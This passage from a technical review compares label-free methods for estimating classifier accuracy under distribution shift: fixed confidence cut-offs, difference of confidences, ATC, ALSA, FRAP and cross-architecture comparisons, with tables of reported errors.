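On the digits, the neural regression reduced the estimation error to about 1.0 points, and the linear one to 7.4. On the natural images, the neural regression's error was 2.9 points, which was worse than counting predictions above 0.7 or 0.8. The linear regression's error was 7.2 points, worse than all three cut-offs. Most of that error came from Caltech, whose images have plain backgrounds and prominent objects. They look very different from the training photographs but are easy to classify, so the large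 distance led the regression to predict an accuracy of 80 percent when it was actually 93. Regression was clearly better where the fixed cut-offs had failed, but the results do not show that it is better in general.

### Later trials of fixed cut-offs

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GNNEvaluator*, tried the same three cut-offs on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them as well as their own features. The networks assigned research papers from three citation networks to one of six subject areas. The researchers trained each of five architectures five times on one citation network and tested it on another. The table shows estimation errors in percentage points, averaged over the architectures.

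| Trained on → tested on | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM → Citation | 37.63 | 33.44 | 27.58 |
| ACM → DBLP | 21.68 | 19.41 | 20.74 |
| Citation → ACM | 39.77 | 34.67 | 28.06 |
| Citation → DBLP | 23.88 | 20.21 | 19.89 |
| DBLP → ACM | 30.29 | 26.27 | 23.98 |
| DBLP → Citation | 33.08 | 28.23 | 23.39 |

Here 0.9 was the best of the three cut-offs in five of the six cases, but it was the worst for both of Deng and Zheng's tasks. Raising the cut-off can only lower the share or leave it unchanged, so because the errors shrank as the cut-off rose, most of these shares must have been too high. Deng and Zheng's shares at 0.9 were all too low. Whether the share is too high or too low therefore depends on the task, and even the best average in the table is more than 19 points off.

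Some of the individual estimates behind these averages were good. For graph convolutional networks trained on the ACM data, the share of predictions with confidence above 0.8 differed from accuracy by only 2.63 points on DBLP. With the same networks and cut-off, the difference on the Citation data was 26.30 points. Someone who had checked the method on DBLP would have had good reason to trust it, but would then have been badly misled by its estimate on Citation.

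*CAME* (2023) reports results for fixed cut-offs on a wider range of images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs for the CIFAR-10 classes, the error in estimated accuracy was 3.00 points at a cut-off of 0.8 and 1.30 at 0.9. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was 1.82 and 1.26 points. These estimates are good, and the higher cut-off was better on both sets. For networks trained on COCO, the lower cut-off was better on all three test collections, with errors of about 2.5 to 3.3 points, compared with 8.0 to 8.4 for the higher one.

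In *CAME*, the best cut-off differed between digit datasets. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the error on SVHN from 10.58 points to 0.99 but increased the error on USPS from 21.18 to 35.13. Deng and Zheng also used a cut-off of 0.9 on SVHN but had an error of 18.43 points, so the low error in *CAME* did not carry over between the two studies.

### Averaging instead of counting

Counting the predictions above a cut-off discards most of the information in their confidences. Suppose a network gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, and on harder data this falls to 0.91. The share above 0.9 stays at 100 percent. If confidence then falls to 0.89, the share drops to zero. The average confidence reflects both changes in proportion to their size, falling from 0.95 to 0.91 and then to 0.89.

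To correct average confidence for a network's overconfidence, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a method that they call the difference of confidences. If $\bar{c}_S$ and $\bar{c}_T$ are the average confidences on source and target data, and $A_S$ is the accuracy on labelled source data, then

$$\text{DoC} = \bar{c}_S - \bar{c}_T, \qquad \hat{A}_T = A_S - \text{DoC}.$$

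Suppose a network has 76 percent accuracy and 84 percent average confidence on source data, and 70 percent average confidence on target data. Average confidence alone puts its target accuracy at 70 percent. The difference of confidences is 14 points, and subtracting it from the source accuracy gives a corrected estimate of 62 percent. This removes the eight points of overconfidence seen on source data, but it assumes that the network is overconfident by the same amount on target data.

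If the true target accuracy is 55 percent, overconfidence has grown to 15 points and the corrected estimate is still seven points too high. A regression can correct for this growth in overconfidence. Suppose that on other shifted datasets, accuracy fell by 1.5 points for each point of confidence lost. A 14-point loss of confidence then implies a 21-point fall in accuracy, which gives the correct 55 percent. Learning the factor of 1.5 requires labelled examples of shifted data, which can be artificial.

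Guillory and colleagues tested both versions on 12 networks trained on ImageNet. They fitted a separate regression for each network on artificially corrupted images and applied it to six natural shifts. Three were versions of a newer ImageNet test set, and the others were video frames, sketches, and artistic renderings such as paintings. They also tested types of corruption not used in the fitting and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard for ImageNet classifiers. The errors below are in percentage points.

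| Method | Natural shifts | Held-out corruptions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume source accuracy is unchanged | 23.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 8.7 | 7.5 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences, no regression | 7.2 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.8 |
| Fréchet distance, with regression | 11.3 | 3.8 | 71.3 |

The Fréchet distance did as well as the difference of confidences on held-out corruptions but worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts. A relation learned from artificial datasets may therefore fail on real ones. This is also a reason for caution about Deng and Zheng's regressions, which they could check on only five real datasets.

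The difference of confidences with regression had roughly half the error of average confidence on each of the natural shifts. Sketches and artistic renderings remained the hardest, and nearly all the estimates were too high. On the artificial shifts, the method was less accurate than average confidence for two of the eight types of corruption, both forms of blur. On ImageNet-A, fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced the error from about 39 points to 29, which is still too large for the estimate to be very useful.

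For one network and one source dataset, subtracting a source average shifts every estimate by the same amount, so the ranking of target datasets and the straightness of the relation on ordinary axes stay the same. The results in Deng and colleagues are consistent with this. For DenseNet-121, an image classifier, on the corrupted versions of ImageNet, a straight line had an $R^2$ of 0.963 with average confidence and 0.964 with the difference of confidences. The two values can differ slightly because Deng and colleagues stretched the axes before fitting the line.

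These results don't fairly compare averaging with counting, because Guillory and colleagues did not test a fixed cut-off. *CAME* lists both kinds of method, and counting has much lower errors. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error is 16.50 points for average confidence, 13.87 for the difference of confidences, and 1.26 for the share of predictions with confidence above 0.9. But some of the rows come from earlier papers, so the classifiers may differ between rows.

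More recent comparisons do not settle whether the share of predictions above a fixed cut-off tracks accuracy, because they no longer test one. Deng and colleagues compared twelve label-free measures in 2025, and Li and colleagues compared several families of estimates in 2026. In both, the only method that counts predictions above a cut-off is ATC, which uses a fitted cut-off.

The newer results show that the difference of confidences does not always have an advantage. Li and colleagues trained networks on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, then tested them on 190 corrupted sets of small photographs and seven collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions. The difference of confidences without regression had an average error of 10.40 points, compared with 7.33 for average confidence after temperature scaling.

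One possible reason is that temperature scaling does not lower every confidence equally. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.999 falls by 3 points, but a confidence of 0.8 falls by 13. Harder data usually contain more predictions with middling confidence, so the correction can grow as the data get harder. The difference of confidences, by contrast, subtracts the same amount from every dataset's average.

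## Choosing the cut-off from labelled examples

Users of a network often have labelled source data even when they have no labels for the target data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, uses the source labels to choose the cut-off.

### Fitting the cut-off and counting

The labelled examples must be ones the network was not trained on. A network often labels its training examples almost perfectly, so a cut-off fitted to them would reflect a higher accuracy than the network reaches on new data.

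ATC gives each of the $n$ source examples a score $s(x)$, such as the network's confidence, and uses the labels to measure the source accuracy $A_S$. It then looks for the cut-off $t$ at which the share of scores above it equals that accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) > t] = A_S$$

From then on, $t$ stays fixed. The estimate for $m$ unlabelled target inputs is the share of their scores above the same cut-off:

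$$\hat{A}_T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[s(x'_j) > t]$$

The ten source predictions below come from the first table of invented predictions, and the target predictions are new. Each half is sorted by confidence separately, so the source and target predictions in a row are not a pair.

| Source confidence | Right? | Target confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | yes | 0.997 | yes |
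| 0.998 | yes | 0.99 | no |
| 0.995 | no | 0.96 | yes |
| 0.993 | yes | 0.93 | yes |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.94 | yes | 0.79 | no |
| 0.91 | yes | 0.71 | yes |
| 0.82 | yes | 0.62 | no |
| 0.66 | no | 0.55 | no |
| 0.48 | no | 0.41 | no |

Seven of the ten source predictions are right, so the cut-off must have seven source confidences above it, as 0.86 does. Five target confidences exceed 0.86, so ATC estimates the target accuracy at 50 percent. The target labels confirm this estimate, but a real user would not have them.

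A cut-off of 0.9 fits the source data equally well but gives an estimate of 40 percent, because the target prediction at 0.88 falls below it. With thousands of source examples, neighbouring scores are usually much closer together, so this ambiguity mostly disappears.

Garg and colleagues also bound the sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate for fresh source data is within $2\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true accuracy, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. At 95 percent probability, the bound is 9.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 3.0 with 10,000. The bound is worst-case, so typical errors are smaller. It does not cover target data that differ from the source data.

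### What must carry over to the target data

ATC does not need to classify every prediction correctly. As before, the errors on the source predictions at 0.995 (wrong but accepted) and 0.82 (right but rejected) cancel out, as do the errors on the target predictions at 0.99 and 0.71.

Now suppose the target prediction at 0.93 had been wrong. The confidences would be the same, so ATC would still estimate 50 percent, but the accuracy would be 40 percent. The earlier identity for the gap between share and accuracy gives the error of any ATC estimate:

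$$\hat{A}_T - A_T = P_T(\text{wrong and above } t) - P_T(\text{right and below } t)$$

Fitting the cut-off makes the two probabilities equal on the source data. The estimate is correct only if they are also equal on the target data, although both can be larger or smaller than on the source data.

Wrong answers above the cut-off no longer balance right answers below it if accuracy changes while the fraction of each type above the cut-off stays the same. For the balance to hold on harder data, a larger fraction of the right answers must usually fall below the cut-off. Suppose a network is 80 percent accurate on source data, with 5 percent of all its predictions wrong but above the cut-off and 5 percent right but below it. If accuracy falls to 60 percent and a quarter of the wrong answers are still above the cut-off, the fraction of right answers below it must rise from one in sixteen to one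 in six. If that fraction stays at one in sixteen, ATC's estimate is about six points too high.

The earlier model with normally distributed margins shows how the error can grow with the size of the shift. If accuracy on the source data is 93.3 percent, ATC sets the cut-off at a confidence of about 0.62. On harder datasets with accuracies of 84.1, 69.1 and 50 percent, its estimates are 87.7, 82.2 and 79.9 percent. The estimates rank the datasets correctly, but the first is about 3.5 points too high and the last is about 30 points too high.

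Real networks may keep a better balance than this model. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every possible shift, so experiments have to show where ATC works.

### Which score to use

The score can be any number that tends to be higher when the network is right. Garg and colleagues tested maximum probability (confidence as defined earlier) and negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Negative entropy is highest, at zero, when one class has all the probability and lowest when all classes have equal probability. Another candidate is the top-two margin, the difference between the two largest probabilities.

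These scores can rank two predictions differently by confidence. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives the example of two images with class probabilities of (.60, .39, .01) and (.55, .23, .22). The network predicts the first class for both.

| Score | (.60, .39, .01) | (.55, .23, .22) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.60 | 0.55 | first image |
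| Negative entropy | −0.72 | −1.00 | first image |
| Top-two margin | 0.21 | 0.32 | second image |

For the first image, the network assigns almost no probability to the third class but a high probability to the second-ranked class. For the second image, the top class has a lower probability but a larger lead over the next class. A cut-off on maximum probability could therefore accept only the first image, while a cut-off on the margin between the top two classes could accept only the second.

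*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that ATC's estimate depends only on how a score ranks the predictions. Squaring every confidence in the worked example moves the cut-off from 0.86 to about 0.74, but the same predictions remain above it, so the estimate doesn't change.

With two classes, the common confidence scores all give the same estimate. If the larger probability is $a$, the other is $1-a$, and maximum probability, negative entropy and the top-two margin all rise with $a$, so they rank examples in the same order. Temperature scaling also preserves this order, so it cannot change the estimate.

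With three or more classes, different confidence scores can rank predictions differently. Maaz and colleagues compare the probabilities (.5, .2, .3) and (.5, .5, 0), which have the same maximum. The second scores higher on both negative entropy and the Euclidean length of the probability vector, another common score, even though the network is split evenly between two classes.

Temperature scaling can also change how predictions rank by maximum probability, and therefore which ones ATC accepts. A temperature of 0.5 raises the maximum probabilities of Kuboyama's two images to about 0.70 and 0.75, so the second image now ranks higher.

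Maaz and colleagues tested six scores, but not the top-two margin, on three text collections: tweets labelled with six emotions, tweets labelled with 20 emojis, and banking queries labelled with 77 intents. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the first two classes of each collection, then the first three, and so on. For each model, they randomly resampled the labelled validation data 1,000 times and fitted the cut-off to each resample.

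With all 20 emojis, the average estimation error was 0.91 points for maximum probability and 1.24 for negative entropy. With all six emotions, negative entropy had a slightly lower error, 1.26 points against 1.33. Maximum probability had the lowest error in 39 of the 75 comparisons on banking queries, 7 of the 18 on emojis and none of the four on emotions. Maaz and colleagues recommend maximum probability, partly because it is the fastest to compute, and report differences of around a tenth of a point between scores.

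Some individual differences were much larger. On the first five banking intents, the error was 16.3 points with maximum probability and 9.9 with entropy. The validation and test data came from the same collections, so these experiments mainly measured sampling error and do not show which score's balance changes least when the data change.

Kuboyama compared maximum probability, negative entropy and the top-two margin on two image networks, each with a CIFAR-10 and a CIFAR-100 version. Kuboyama judged each score by how well it ranked errors near the bottom, and each was the best in at least one of the four cases. Ranking errors low should help ATC, but Kuboyama did not use the scores to estimate accuracy.

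Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues combine several scores in MOVAL, their tool for estimating performance without labels. MOVAL adjusts each score on labelled validation data, and one of its extensions of ATC fits a separate cut-off for each class. In their image classification and segmentation tests, combining scores gave the most accurate and robust estimates.

### The 2022 results

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on photographs, satellite images, microscope images, handwritten digits and text. They used DenseNet-121 and a ResNet for most image collections, DistilBERT for text, and a four-layer network for digits.

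The next table gives estimation errors in percentage points after temperature scaling on source data, averaged over four training runs. The image results are for DenseNet-121, except those on digits.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC, maximum probability | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newer photographs | 6.89 | 6.07 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
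| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 13.10 | 10.14 | 4.75 | 4.94 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images, later years and separate regions | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Cells from other experimental batches | 4.84 | 5.98 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.81 | 14.56 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
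| Online comments about particular groups | 11.03 | 10.99 | 7.14 | 7.14 |

Both versions of ATC had lower errors than either average confidence or the difference of confidences in every row. On the natural ImageNet shifts, which were three newer test sets and a collection of sketches, ATC with entropy was off by 0.80 points, compared with 6.02 for average confidence and 6.23 for a method based on disagreement between two networks.

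On text, ATC either brought a smaller improvement or left more error. On Amazon reviews, where DistilBERT predicted star ratings from one to five, average confidence was off by only 2.38 points, so ATC could not improve on it by much. When the task was to detect toxic language in online comments, ATC's error was 7.14 points. Both scores gave the same result on this task because it has two classes.

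Temperature scaling usually helped ATC, but not always. With negative entropy, it cut the error on natural ImageNet shifts from 2.06 to 0.80 points but raised it on corrupted ImageNet images from 2.61 to 4.89. ResNet-50's error on corrupted images also rose, from 2.12 to 5.06. With maximum probability, scaling reduced DenseNet-121's error from 3.88 to 2.17 on natural shifts and from 3.34 to 2.53 on corrupted images. Someone who does not know which kind of shift to expect might therefore prefer maximum probability, even though negative entropy had the best single result.

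The errors were also much larger, roughly 7 to 20 points after scaling, when the test images showed kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data.

Each scatter plot in the study shows one network, and each point is a different dataset. For ATC with entropy after scaling, a line fitted to the points was usually close to the diagonal. This is evidence that the share of predictions above a fitted cut-off can nearly equal one network's accuracy across many datasets. Results for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 were often similar, so the fitting procedure worked for both. However, Garg and colleagues fitted a new cut-off for each network, so the results do not show that one cut-off suits different networks.

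The results also do not show how much of ATC's success comes from fitting the cut-off, because Garg and colleagues did not test fixed cut-offs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a fixed cut-off of 0.9 had an error of 1.26 points in *CAME*, which is lower than either ATC result in the table, but the networks may differ, so this comparison is inconclusive. On digits, ATC's errors of 2.4 to 3.5 points were far below the 17.9 to 24.8 points of Deng and Zheng's fixed cut-offs, but the networks and some test sets were different.

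### Replacing the single cut-off

Later researchers kept the labelled source data but changed what they learn from it. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) argue in *ALSA* that softmax probabilities discard useful information. They use the raw scores to estimate how likely each prediction is to be right, instead of counting it as right or wrong.

ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the raw-score vectors of the source examples. An anchor $j$ has a position, a strength $p_j$ and a number $v_j$ that controls how quickly its influence fades. Anchors with a positive strength mark regions where the network tends to be right, and those with a negative strength mark regions where it tends to be wrong. If $d_j$ is the distance from a prediction to anchor $j$, based on the angle between the two vectors, the estimated probability that the prediction is right is

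$$q = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_j p_j\, e^{-v_j^2 d_j^2}\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose two anchors have strengths of 3 and −2 and are at distances of 0.1 and 0.5 from a prediction, with $v = 2$ for both. Their influences are 2.88 and −0.74, which add up to 2.15 and give a probability of about 0.90. ALSA estimates accuracy by averaging the probabilities for all predictions on the target data. If a prediction is too far from every anchor, ALSA assigns it the probability that a random guess is correct, $1/c$ for $c$ classes.

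Training on labelled source data sets the anchors' positions, strengths and rates of fading. Training stops when the average probability is within 0.001 percentage points of source accuracy. As with ATC, the estimate therefore matches accuracy on the source data, but it may not match accuracy after a shift.

ATC's error averaged 8.1 points over ten image and text test sets, compared with 3.3 for ALSA's main version. About half of ATC's total error came from one collection, photographs of office objects from three sources, where its error was 41.55 points and ALSA's was 7.77. ATC was more accurate than ALSA on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-100 and a newer ImageNet test set. On the ImageNet set, its error was 0.75 points, compared with 3.22 for ALSA.

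Liu and colleagues also tested both methods on graph neural networks that classify research papers, using papers from different years. They report the estimation error and Pearson's correlation between estimated and true accuracy.

| Network | ATC error | ATC correlation | ALSA error | ALSA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GraphSAGE | 25.31 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
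| GAT | 23.89 | 0.55 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| GIN | 32.28 | 0.82 | 2.14 | 0.46 |

For GCN and GraphSAGE, ATC's estimates were almost perfectly linearly related to accuracy but were wrong by 20 to 25 points. They could still have been used to tell in which years accuracy was higher, but not how high it was. Correcting them would require labels from at least some of the later years. For GIN, by contrast, ALSA's estimates had a small error but correlated much less strongly with accuracy than ATC's did.

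### Comparing predictions with another reference

A cut-off on confidence cannot reveal that a network confidently predicts one class too often. Suppose a radar detector assigns every echo a probability of 0.9 for background clutter and 0.1 for a target. If half the echoes are targets, its accuracy is 50 percent. Average confidence would put the estimated accuracy at 90 percent, and ATC would put it at 100 percent if its cut-off is below 0.9.

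Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, address this problem by comparing the detector's probabilities with the proportions of labels in the training data. They calculate the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that would turn the distribution of predictions into the distribution of labels. For example, if every prediction gives clutter a probability of 0.9, but half the training labels were clutter and half were targets, then half the predictions must move 0.1 of their probability to clutter and the other half must move 0.9 to target, so that each is completely certain. The average amount moved is 0.5, which is the correct error rate.

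The method depends on the label proportions. If 90 percent of the new echoes were clutter, the detector would be 90 percent accurate, but the estimate would still be 50 percent. Zang and colleagues tested this method and a version with a learned threshold on public radar measurements with different degrees of shift. Both consistently beat the existing label-free methods in the comparison.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a second model, either CLIP or SigLIP. Both were trained on large collections of images paired with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. The paper's method, FRAP, fits a cut-off the same way as ATC but uses a different score.

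FRAP first sets the second model's temperature so that its probabilities on the unlabelled target data are as close as possible to the tested network's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. To get the score, it multiplies the tested network's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adds up the results.

Suppose the tested network gives probabilities of (.7, .2, .1). If the second model gives the same probabilities, the score is 0.54. If it gives (.3, .6, .1), the averaged probabilities are about (.52, .38, .10) and the score falls to 0.45. The tested network's confidence is 0.7 in both cases, so ATC would treat them the same. FRAP can place the cut-off between the two scores and count the prediction as right only in the first case.

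Over 18 combinations of dataset and shift, the average error was 6.53 points for FRAP with CLIP, 8.45 for ATC with maximum probability and 8.48 for ATC with entropy. The next-best method after FRAP, an older one that combines a transport distance with a learned threshold, had an only slightly higher error of 6.72. With SigLIP and a fixed temperature instead of one fitted to the target data, FRAP's error fell to 5.65.

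To see how much the second model contributed, Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced its predictions with random probabilities. The error was 8.10 points, close to ATC's, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the information in the second model's predictions. But treating CLIP's labels as correct gave an error of 10.32 points, so they could not simply replace the missing labels.

FRAP's advantage also varied widely between datasets. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its error with CLIP was 3.24 points, against 14.11 for ATC with maximum probability. On corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes, ATC had the lower error, 3.36 points against 9.98 for FRAP. On satellite images, ATC with entropy had the lowest error of all the methods, 2.33 points.

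### How stable are ATC's own results?

ATC's errors differ considerably between the three image studies, even on similar data. The table below gives its errors in the tests by Garg and colleagues (2022), Liu and colleagues (2025), and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026). The 2022 and 2026 figures are for maximum probability, and the 2022 figures also use temperature scaling.

| Target data | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
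|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newer photographs | 3.02 | 1.27 to 4.59 | 12.00 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 4.25 | 2.28 | 14.11 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 4.75 | 3.85 | 19.48 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 2.17 | 0.75 | 2.45 |
| Satellite images | 2.70 | not tested | 2.60 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.62 | 5.82 to 5.90 | not tested |

The results for ImageNet and satellite images are fairly consistent, although the exact test sets differ. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the largest error is about six times the smallest. On Amazon reviews, ATC was the best method in 2022 but the worst of those tested in 2025, behind even plain average confidence.

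The CIFAR results may depend on how far the networks had been trained. Li, Zhao and colleagues averaged over networks saved at different stages of training, whereas Garg and colleagues reported results for the final networks. A partly trained network may spread its confidence differently, and a cut-off that makes the share of confident predictions match its accuracy on source data may not do so on corrupted images. If so, ATC's error on a fully trained network is a poor guide to its error on a partly trained version of the same network.

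## Comparing networks of different architectures

Someone may need to choose between several networks for one set of unlabelled images, rather than follow one network across datasets. A single confidence cut-off would help with this choice if networks with a larger share of predictions above it were also more accurate. It would be more useful still if the same line related that share to accuracy for every network.

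Hardly anyone has tested this directly. *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network* (2022) compares two models with the same F-measure (0.92), a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The same confidence cut-off divided the two models' errors differently, as it did in other models, so the paper concludes that no universal cut-off exists. For any one model, the fitted cut-off stayed the same on random samples of 10 to 100 percent of the test set. But random samples of one test set differ only by chance, so this doesn't show that the cut-off would stay the same if the data changed.

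The larger studies use substitutes for the share of predictions above a common confidence cut-off: average confidence, a cut-off fitted separately to each network, and the share of predictions a network can keep at a required accuracy.

### Average confidence across hundreds of networks

*What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 573 classifiers to test which label-free measures rank classifiers correctly. The ImageNet pool had 173 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 89 vision-language models such as CLIP, and the CIFAR-10 pool had 65 networks. The table shows how strongly accuracy on source data, average confidence and ATC each correlate (Spearman) with accuracy on each test set.

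| Test set | Source accuracy | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newer photographs | 0.954 | 0.711 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 0.505 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, artistic renderings | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, newer photographs | 0.983 | 0.837 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, strong noise | 0.641 | 0.051 | 0.219 |
| Camelyon17, tumour slides | −0.021 | 0.192 | −0.111 |

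Average confidence ranked the ImageNet networks fairly well, but not well enough to choose reliably between two similar ones. It was almost useless on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

ATC did much better on ImageNet, partly because it matches each network's accuracy on source data by construction. It would therefore rank the networks perfectly on that data without predicting anything. The newer ImageNet photographs are a similar case, since source accuracy alone already has a correlation of 0.954. The artistic renderings are a harder test because source accuracy ranked the networks poorly on them. ATC still reached 0.950 there, so the confidences must have added a lot of information.

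Source accuracy is a poor predictor partly because the pool mixes different kinds of network. When Tu and colleagues plotted accuracy on the renderings against accuracy on ImageNet, the vision-language models fell along different lines from the other networks, and sometimes from one another.

These correlations measure ordering only, so they give no slope for turning a share into an accuracy.

A measure can also follow accuracy closely for one network but fail to do so across networks. Deng and colleagues tested average energy, which uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw scores. Unlike the probabilities, energy changes when the same number is added to every raw score. For DenseNet-121 on corrupted ImageNet images, a linear fit between energy and accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.976. Across 270 networks on the newer ImageNet photographs, energy had a rank correlation of −0.230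 with accuracy. Tu and colleagues also found no clear relation using raw scores, and suggest that different networks produce raw scores in very different ranges. Softmax removes only some of these differences, because networks can still differ in how widely their scores are spread.

### How accurate the most confident predictions are

Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, the broadest evidence on architectures. For each network, they used labels to find the largest share of predictions that could be kept, starting with the most confident, while meeting a required accuracy. For one vision transformer, that share was 47 percent at 99 percent accuracy and 80 percent at 95 percent accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, never exceeded 95 percent accuracy at any share. Yet it was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer that exceeded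 95 percent at every share below 50 percent.

Finding this coverage requires labels, so it can't replace the share of predictions above a fixed cut-off. But the comparison shows that $a_{\text{high}}$, the accuracy of predictions above the cut-off, differs between networks.

If each network's cut-off is set to keep its most confident 49 percent of images, the two shares are equal, but $a_{\text{high}}$ is above 95 percent for ViT-B/32-SAM and no more than 95 percent for EfficientNet-V2-XL. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall, so its $a_{\text{low}}$ must be higher. Because the networks have the same share but different accuracies, no formula that uses only the share could give both accuracies.

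EfficientNet-V2-XL is also an exception to the usual expectation that a stricter confidence cut-off leaves more accurate predictions. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots the network's error rate against the share of predictions kept. The error rate never fell below 5 percent, and at small shares it rose as the cut-off became stricter.

Galil and colleagues compared all 523 networks by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The networks scored from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The Spearman correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, so a network's accuracy barely predicted how well its confidence separated right predictions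 from wrong ones.

The advantage of vision transformers depended on how they were trained. Only vision transformers could keep more than 30 percent of the images at 99 percent accuracy, and those that did came from a few training recipes. Galil and colleagues found no convincing explanation for why these recipes worked better. In eight pairs of transformers that differed only in whether they had been pretrained on a larger image collection, pretraining raised AUROC by just 0.16 on a scale of 100. The successful recipes all processed 4,096 images per training step, against 2,048 or fewer for the rest, but the researchers doubted that a twofold difference could explain such a large gap.

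Distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network (the teacher), gave the clearest improvement. Among networks with the same architecture, it nearly always raised AUROC, even when the teacher's own confidence separated right from wrong predictions poorly.

Cattelan and Silva found that much of the difference between networks disappears if one replaces the confidence score. They subtract the mean from a network's raw scores, divide the results by their $p$-norm and take the largest value:

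$$g = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar{z}}{\|z - \bar{z}\|_p}, \qquad \|v\|_p = \Bigl(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

For the earlier raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 and $p = 2$, this gives about 0.77. Doubling the raw scores would raise the softmax confidence from 0.844 to 0.980 but leave $g$ at 0.77. The new score therefore does not depend on the overall size of the raw scores, which can vary from one input to the next. The value of $p$ comes from labelled examples, and larger values give more weight to the leading classes.

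With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2 percent error rate on 55.3 percent of the images. It could not reach that rate on any share of them with softmax confidence. Of the 84 ImageNet networks in the study, 58 improved considerably. For the others, including the older VGG16, softmax confidence was already about as good as anything the researchers tried.

After the change, ranking the networks by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by performance on their most confident predictions, or by how many images they could keep at a required accuracy. The poor confidence estimates of some accurate networks therefore came mostly from how their raw scores were converted into a confidence. The raw scores contained the information needed to separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

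This is the closest thing to a common relation across architectures, but it doesn't provide a label-free estimate. It concerns ordering, and it requires labels both to choose $p$ and to find the share that meets the required accuracy. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose a $p$ that gave nearly the best result on ImageNet. Proving that a score is the best available takes many more labels. In six tests on several architecture families, Kuboyama had to read between 70 and 87 percent of the labels to identify the best of three confidence scores with certainty.

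The new score also kept its advantage when the data changed. ResNet-50's accuracy was 80.84 percent on ImageNet and 69.77 percent on the newer photographs. Its accuracy on the newer photographs could be brought back to 80.84 percent by excluding those with the lowest scores. This kept 76.2 percent of the photographs when they were ranked by softmax confidence and 78.7 percent when they were ranked by the new score.

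### How pooling can hide or create a line

In 2017, Guo and colleagues concluded that calibration had been getting worse as networks became more accurate. Across the 523 networks that Galil and colleagues studied, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was close to zero. The two may be unrelated, or opposite trends may cancel out. The next table gives Spearman correlations within some of the families. In the third column, a positive value means that the more accurate networks in a family were better calibrated.

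| Family | Networks | Accuracy and calibration | Accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| ViT | 31 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
| DLA | 10 | −0.90 | 0.64 |

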